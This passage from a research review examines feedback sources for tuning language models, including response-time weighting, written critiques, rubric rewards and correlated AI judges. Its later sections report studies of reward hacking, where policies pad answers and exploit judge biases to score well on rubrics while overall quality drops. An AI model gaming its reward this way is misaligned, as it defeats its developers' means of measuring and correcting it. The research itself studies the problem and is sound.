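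Raters agreed moderately on which response was better (a kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on which exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues regard these differences as information, since raters weren't asked to mark every flaw and might accept each other's marks. Some of the detail may still be noise, and the researchers could check this by showing raters one another's marks.

### What response time reveals

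People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. The drift-diffusion model from psychology describes this using evidence that starts at zero and changes randomly, with an average drift per unit of time, v, equal to the rater's reward gap. The rater picks the first response if the evidence reaches b and the second if it reaches −b. The probability of picking the first is σ(2bv), so the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model when b = ½. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also notes this link to Bradley–Terry for its version of the drift-diffusion model.

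Let Z be 1 for the first response and −1 for the second, and let T be the time taken. The evidence ends at bZ and has drifted by vT on average, so

v × average T = b × average Z.

Response times are most useful when the gap between two answers is so large that choices stop being informative. Widening the gap from 3 to 6 points raises the share of correct choices only from 95% to 99.8%, but it cuts the average response time by 45%. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same model to show that a reward model given only a few choices as examples cannot adapt to every new type of rater, and that adding response times removes this obstacle.

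The formula assumes that everyone has the same gap. In the 70–30 example, where the average gap is −0.2, the pooled averages of Z and T give +0.13, which still favours A. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by weighting each choice by w(t) before averaging. With b = ½, a choice after 0.1 units of time counts as 3.0 points, one after 0.25 units as 0.31, and one after 0.5 units as 0.01. They prove that the average of Z × w(T) equals the average gap however preferences vary, and that no other smooth weighting does this. In the example, the weighted average is −0.2, so B wins. The method works even if every rater is anonymous and makes only one choice.

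The developer doesn't know b but can estimate it from the quickest answers. When λ is large, the average of exp(−λt) depends almost entirely on those answers. The negative logarithm of that average, divided by √(2λ), approaches b as λ grows, regardless of the raters' gaps. With many response pairs, Echenique and colleagues recover the average preference by regressing the weighted choices on the differences between the responses' features. As the amount of data grows without limit, the distortion falls to 1, below the bound D that applies to choices alone.

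Several assumptions look doubtful for language models. One is that all raters share the same b, meaning that they need equally strong evidence before choosing. Someone who clicks without reading has a low b, but the method wrongly treats a fast click as a strong preference and gives it a large weight. Another is that response time measures only deliberation, although a long answer may take minutes to read. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems.

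In simulations, the error of a choice-only fit levelled off while the error of the paper's method kept falling. The real data came from 98 people choosing between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the method's estimated preferences had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the average of the participants' individual fits, compared with about 0.994 for a choice-only fit. Both estimates are close to that average, and comparing two amounts and a delay is a simpler task than comparing two essays.

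In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) tested response time as a signal of preference strength in comparisons of language model answers. Their method assumes only that a given rater's faster choices reflect stronger preferences. It ranks each rater's comparisons by speed, then uses the Plackett–Luce model to train the reward model so that the gaps between its scores for the two answers follow the same ranking. In simulations, it matched a Bradley–Terry fit with 61% to 83% as much data. Response time didn't help on MultiPref, a dataset from 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the extra questions in that study, such as requests for justifications, obscured the link between response time and preference strength.

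The same study tried other measures of preference strength. Asking raters whether a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.41). Using agreement among the four raters of each pair raised accuracy by 3.0 points, and matched the ordinary fit with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires several people to read each pair, so using fewer pairs doesn't necessarily save hours of work.

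### Critiques that change the text

A written critique can name a fault and suggest a remedy, but a pipeline may still reduce it to a number. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators describe what private information a response leaked or what it wrongly left out. An AI judge uses these notes to score new responses to the same prompt, or a reward model learns from them in advance. Either way, the policy receives only one average score per response, without the reasons behind it. The notes can make that score more accurate.

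Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, keep the critique as text and use it to improve another text, such as a prompt, a drawing written in code or the formula of a molecule. The loop works like this:

1. A language model writes a first version from the task description.
2. The model reads the best version so far and all earlier feedback, then writes a new version.
3. An evaluator compares the new version with the best one and returns a choice and an explanation.
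4. The explanation joins the feedback, whichever version won. If the new version won, it becomes the best.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget runs out or the versions stop improving.

The choice shows whether a change helped, and the explanation suggests what to change next. Suppose a drawing has 20 features, ten of them wrong. If a critic names one wrong feature per round, the model can fix the drawing in ten rounds. If the model changes a random feature each round and is told only whether the drawing improved, it needs about 59 rounds on average. Under idealised assumptions, Lee and colleagues derive a much larger advantage for explanations, which they offer as motivation, not a guarantee.

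The experiments covered three kinds of task, including drawings and prompts. GPT-5-mini judged the drawings, and those made with five rounds of the loop won 50% to 100% of comparisons against drawings from a model that had seen the judge's criteria. For prompts, the loop beat GEPA, a specialised optimiser, on two of four benchmarks and lost on the other two. With Qwen3-8B, it also beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, on all four. On the fact-checking benchmark HoVer, the loop scored 60.0% and GRPO scored 38.7%.

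The goal for the molecules was to bind to one of six proteins while remaining suitable as drugs. The loop averaged 9.91 on a simulated docking score, compared with 9.46 for the best specialised method. Lee and colleagues also varied the feedback.

| Feedback to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Choice and explanation | 9.91 |
| Choice only | 8.17 |
| None (independent attempts) | 8.13 |
| Explanations shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

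The choice alone added almost nothing here, while the explanation added 1.74 points. However, the explanations contained docking results, chemical measurements and comparisons with known compounds, which the choice-only version did not receive. The experiment therefore measures the effect of that extra evidence as much as the effect of putting it into words. No person supplied feedback in any of the three tasks.

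Wrong explanations did more harm than having none. For the protein PPARG, shuffling a quarter of the explanations cut the score from 10.19 to 8.16, close to the choice-only version's 8.00. Scores for other proteins fell less.

Feedback Descent can produce an improved prompt that can be reused, but it doesn't change the weights of the model that wrote the prompt. CH-Wang and colleagues instead use the revisions as training data, so the tuned model can produce better answers without a critique. Revising at use time avoids retraining and lets preferences change between requests, but it requires more computation for every answer.

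A method that works with text can also still depend on a scalar score. In *Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a language model analyses several candidate answers, combines their strengths and revises the result. A reward model selects which candidates to analyse and which answer to return, so the method can still return an answer that exploits the reward model. After three rounds, the method scored 8.4 on Arena-Hard 2, compared with 6.0 for an earlier method that revises answers one at a time. On a mathematics benchmark, it scored lower than the earlier method, 28.2 against 32.0.

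### Letting people correct the preference model

Language can also carry information from the preference model back to the person. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, show people what a model has inferred from their choices and let them edit it. A language model first lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, and groups these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. The language model then compares options on each dimension, and a linear fit finds the matching direction in the space of 4,096-number vectors that represent the options. Ten weights, one per dimension, can then describe a person's taste in films.

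After each choice, the program displays three inferences about what the person likes. The person's responses to them form a rough estimate θ̄ of the weights θ, and the fit minimises

Bradley–Terry loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The last term pulls the weights towards what the person approved, with strength μ. In two experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, with 20 choices each. The table gives the change in accuracy on held-out choices, in percentage points.

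| Change to the method | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones, choices only | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Add feedback: keep or remove each inference | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Add feedback: pick one of five levels | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The feedback helped most after only a few choices, when there was little other information to use. Five levels of feedback can convey more than a keep-or-remove button, but they produced a smaller gain on dilemmas. The names contributed less to the result in the first row than it may appear, because ten unnamed dimensions, chosen to capture as much variation as possible, predicted film choices about as well.

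In every group, participants preferred the summaries that used their feedback, even in the film group, where accuracy did not improve. Their preference is therefore weak evidence that the feedback made the model more accurate. The method may be harder to apply to chatbots. For language model responses, 15 dimensions such as conciseness captured only 6% of the variation, and no participants tested the method on such responses.

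### What a rater's time buys

More feedback data does not always improve alignment. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set barely improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. Each took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to label and cost $0.10 to $0.70, so a fair comparison between kinds of feedback holds rater time equal rather than the number of labels.

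CH-Wang and colleagues come closest to that comparison. Their raters took 419 seconds on average to choose between two responses and 455 seconds to complete the full procedure with marks and reasons, only 9% longer. They evidently spent most of that time reading. In the time it took to label 277 pairs with the full procedure, raters who only made choices could have labelled about 300, and two dozen extra pairs seem unlikely to make up a difference of 169 Elo points. The prompts were deliberately difficult and the answers long, so marking could add proportionally more time when answers are short.

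The result still doesn't show that the raters' marks caused the improvement. Llama wrote the revisions, and it may have fixed faults that nobody marked. A control in which Llama revised the same responses without marks would show how much of the improvement depended on human judgement, but CH-Wang and colleagues did not include one.

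## AI judges, written criteria and automatic checks as sources of reward

If Llama fixed faults that nobody had marked, the training data reflected its standards as well as the raters'. Many current pipelines go further and use no human judgments of individual responses. People instead define what counts as good in advance, by writing principles, criteria or tests that a model or program applies to every response.

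### Where human judgement enters

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was an early design of this kind. People wrote a short list of general principles, and a language model judged which of two responses followed them better. Its judgements replaced human comparisons for harmlessness, while people still compared responses for helpfulness. A reward model learned from both, as in ordinary RLHF except that an AI rater supplied some of the labels. People could correct a fault by rewording a principle and having the model relabel everything, which costs far less than a new round of human labelling. But every harmlessness label depended on one model's interpretation of the principles. If that model treated refusals as always harmless, the labels on all borderline requests would lean towards refusal.

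Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace today's rubric rewards back to this method. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one particular prompt. A judge model decides which criteria a response meets, and in a common version

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights.

In a rubric, criteria with negative weights describe faults. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a medical benchmark. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model instead writes the criteria from the question and a reference answer, so expert judgement enters only through the reference answer.

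Rubrics can also be learned from comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains two models to predict recorded preferences, one that writes the criteria and one that judges responses against them. For research reports, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that criteria from a generator trained on human preferences worked better than general criteria written by people.

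A developer who dislikes the tuned model's behaviour can read the rubric and change the criterion responsible, which isn't possible with a learned score. But a criterion missing from a prompt's rubric affects the rewards for every response to that prompt, and a judge that consistently misreads criteria affects the rewards on every prompt.

With an automatic check, human judgement goes into choosing the problem and writing the reference answer or the tests. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that training on one set of expert-built software tasks raised the model's score on a coding benchmark from 86.9% to 92.1%. Any error in a check applies to every response and remains until someone repairs the check. If a check accepts 0.5 but not 1/2, for example, the policy learns to avoid fractions. Models can also write the tests. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on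 a family of open models, describes filtering some of the code in the supervised training data with test cases from GPT-4.1.

### Noise averages out, bias does not

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

score = true reward + B + ε,

where B is the combined effect of the judge's biases on this response and ε is random noise. In these terms, reward hacking is training that raises the average of B.

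Suppose a short answer is half a point better than a long one, and the judge follows a Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale of 1. Without bias, the judge prefers the short answer 62% of the time, and a majority of 101 independent judgements picks it 99% of the time. If the judge has a one-point bias towards long answers, it prefers the long answer 62% of the time, and using a majority of 101 judgements raises the chance of picking this worse answer to 99%.

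Adding other judges helps to the extent that their errors differ. If each judge's error has variance v and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average of n judges has variance v[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. That equals the variance for

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5 no panel is worth more than two independent judges.

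### Can the theory treat an AI judge as a person?

Qiu and colleagues say that their theory applies to AI feedback "as is", because measurements have shown AI feedback to be close to human feedback. Every step of Theorem 3.1 does still hold if the AI judge's rewards replace the ideal person's, but the tuned model then converges to the judge's preferences.

Agreement rates make it hard to tell how far an AI judge's preferences are from people's. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a judge adds 1.5 points to B because B sounds confident. If each pair is equally common, the judge agrees with a human rater 64% of the time, while two human raters agree with each other 67% of the time, so by this measure the judge is nearly as good as a person. Yet even with unlimited labels from the judge, the theory's decoder would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.59 and 0.36,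 which favour B. The probabilities for the ideal person are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which favour C.

The claim therefore requires that the judge's errors have no consistent direction, which is a stronger premise than resemblance. Human raters don't fully meet this condition either, since they share a preference for longer responses. But they also have many biases that differ from person to person and partly cancel across a thousand raters, whereas labels from one model all have the same biases, however many are collected.

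### How judges compare with people and with one another

Strong AI judges come close to human experts when grading single criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues used three frontier models as references, and their judgments scored 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1 (a measure of agreement with a maximum of 100) against those of medical and science graders. These scores are within the range of agreement between human graders.

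*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families against a harder standard, the majority view of 100 people per item. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Individual judges matched the human majority 64% to 72% of the time. A majority vote of all nine matched it 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of items. Some of these errors arise from the standard itself, because a judge who sides with 45 of the 100 people counts as wrong. But allowing for how divided people were explained only 7% of the shortfall.

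In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the same effect on preference pairs. Their main panel consisted of five small open models, each prompted in two styles.

| Judges | Task | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from small open models | RewardBench | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
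| The same three | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.60 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 9 from seven families (Kohli) | Sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The frontier judges erred on about 8% of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 37% for the open models, but their errors were more correlated. They tended to be wrong on the same pairs, so their agreement was weak evidence that a label was correct. On the safety pairs, their average accuracy was only 71%, and a majority vote lowered it to 68%.

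Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 between repeated votes by MiniMax models, so any number of repeated votes gives no more information than about 1.5 independent votes. For small Qwen3 judges, the correlation was at least 0.94.

Kohli found that established methods of combining judges' votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers. *CARE* (2026) points out that such methods usually assume judges make independent errors, and instead models the factors that judges share, such as a preference for long or formal answers. People share errors too. Kohli reports 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for people on three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

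These correlations don't reveal whether the errors would mislead a policy. Nine judges might misjudge the same pairs for unrelated reasons, favouring the longer answer in one pair and the shorter in the next. A reward model trained on thousands of such pairs could average the errors out. The harm comes from errors that follow a pattern the policy can exploit, and several measurements point to patterns of this kind:

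- In *When the Judge Changes*, harmless padding influenced every judge's verdicts, though the effect was about a quarter as large for a strong judge as for the weakest. MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too. Some also overrated models from their own provider.
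- In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges from different vendors agreed with one another more than with the reference labels. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tuned Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial rubrics with up to twelve judges. Three frontier models graded the results. On HealthBench, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20 as the judge and 0.37 with GPT-OSS 20B, although GPT-OSS 20B agreed more closely with the frontier graders. Training with Gemma 4 26B, an open model, led to a score of 0.45. Grading with Gemma cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6.

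Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier graders about equally well on the hard medical tasks, with an F1 score of about 0.76. Training with Gemma as the judge gave one of the best results, but a Qwen3 8B policy that used Qwen3 8B as its judge performed worse than before training. A judge that misses the same kinds of errors the policy makes would have this effect, but Plesner and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

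Mahmoud and colleagues followed such failures through training. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately with a stronger one, GPT-OSS 120B. At each checkpoint, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to receive credit and measured the share where all three frontier models rejected that credit. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors, but both judges made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions. For example, both gave full credit for half of a two-part requirement or for a claim that the response only implied.

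### Meeting the criteria without the quality

A rubric for a question about how much of a painkiller an adult may take in a day might give 5 points for the correct limit, 3 for a warning about other medicines with the same ingredient, 3 for saying when to call a doctor, 1 for a summary and 1 for clear layout. An answer with the correct limit and one of the 3-point items scores 8/13, the same as an answer that omits the limit and does everything else. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this kind of compensation as a cause of reward hacking.

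The judge's separate verdicts preserve more of the rubric author's intent than a single score can. Five yes-or-no verdicts have 32 possible patterns, which anyone can read, but their weighted sum has only 14 possible values, and the policy receives only the sum.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when the judge is good but the rubric is incomplete. They had the three frontier models compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without a rubric.

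| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

One likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A longer answer has more chances to earn credit and risks little. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational.

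No people took part in these comparisons, and the frontier models may have penalised length for its own sake. The training rubrics were also generated automatically, so some of the gap may reflect poor rubrics rather than a loss of expert intent. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that generated rubrics often miss relevant qualities, count the same quality twice or even reward the opposite of what they should. But Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same pattern on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and 76.1% of the weight rewarded presence. *Autorubric* (2026) similarly found, in a small run on expert-curated criteria, that style and format improved most while some factual criteria remained unmet.

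*Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a reward that penalises unnecessary or incorrect content. A judge splits each response into units and finds the share that are both necessary and correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of this share and the usual rubric score. With equal weights, a padded answer with a rubric score of 0.9 and 30% useful content gets 0.45, while a concise one with a rubric score of 0.7 and 90% useful content gets 0.79. However, the judge has to decide what is necessary, which brings back some of the holistic judgement that the rubric was meant to replace.

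None of this shows that a learned score would have done better. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Viswanathan and colleagues titled *Checklists are better than reward models for aligning language models*. The rubric experiments support a narrower claim, that a rubric preserves the parts of its author's intent that the author wrote down, and tuning can sacrifice the rest. With a rubric, an unsatisfactory result is at least easier to trace to a particular criterion than with a learned score.

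### What current pipelines use

Reports on open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 describe quite different mixtures of these reward sources. Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model, went through supervised training, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. For each of the 200,000 pairs in the preference stage, the developers labelled a response from Qwen 3 32B as preferred and one from the much weaker Qwen 3 0.6B as rejected, without anyone judging the responses. These pairs therefore treat every consistent difference between the two Qwen models as a preference, whether or not people care about it. DPO on the pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a coding benchmark from 67.8 to 75.1, although the model's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 94.4 to 92.4. The reinforcement learning stage used about 100,000 prompts, with automatic checks where possible and a language model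 as judge elsewhere.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models still use human comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describe reinforcement learning across many task environments, followed by a separate RLHF stage. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses Nano's RLHF data, which combines HelpSteer3 (a dataset of human preferences), votes from Chatbot Arena and synthetic safety examples. The reward model is a large language model that reasons about two responses before comparing them. The developers correct a known length bias by hand, adjusting the rewards for response length and adding a bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality.

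*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs furthest from RLHF. DeepSeek first trained specialist models, using rules and test cases to score answers that a program can check. For other tasks, it dropped the scalar reward model and had the policy itself grade responses against rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's grading along with its answers. DeepSeek says this makes scoring robust and needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". It then distilled more than ten specialists into one model.

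| Pipeline | Human comparisons | Reward where no program can check | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Train the reward model | Reward model with a single score | None |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Used in the RLHF stage | Language model that compares pairs | Earlier stage |
| Olmo 3 Think | None in the preference pairs | Language model as judge | Final stage |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Kind and number of annotations not given | The policy itself, with rubrics | Specialist training |

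All four begin with supervised training and later use reinforcement learning to raise a score. The middle step of the original pipeline, training a network to learn a single score from human comparisons, remains in altered form in Nemotron and is missing from the other two recent models. Some recent runs also drop the KL penalty. The Nemotron 3.5 Super experiments had none, and Plesner and colleagues trained with no effective penalty. The formula for the optimum π⋆ doesn't describe such runs, since without a penalty the optimum is whatever scores highest.

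Outsiders can't tell from the reports how much of the reward comes from new human judgement and how much from preferences the judge model absorbed in its own training. DeepSeek's account of its pipeline omits how many annotations people supplied, what they annotated and who wrote the rubrics. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one stage of "verifiable" rewards that covers chat and safety as well as mathematics, so the word evidently includes more than exact checks.
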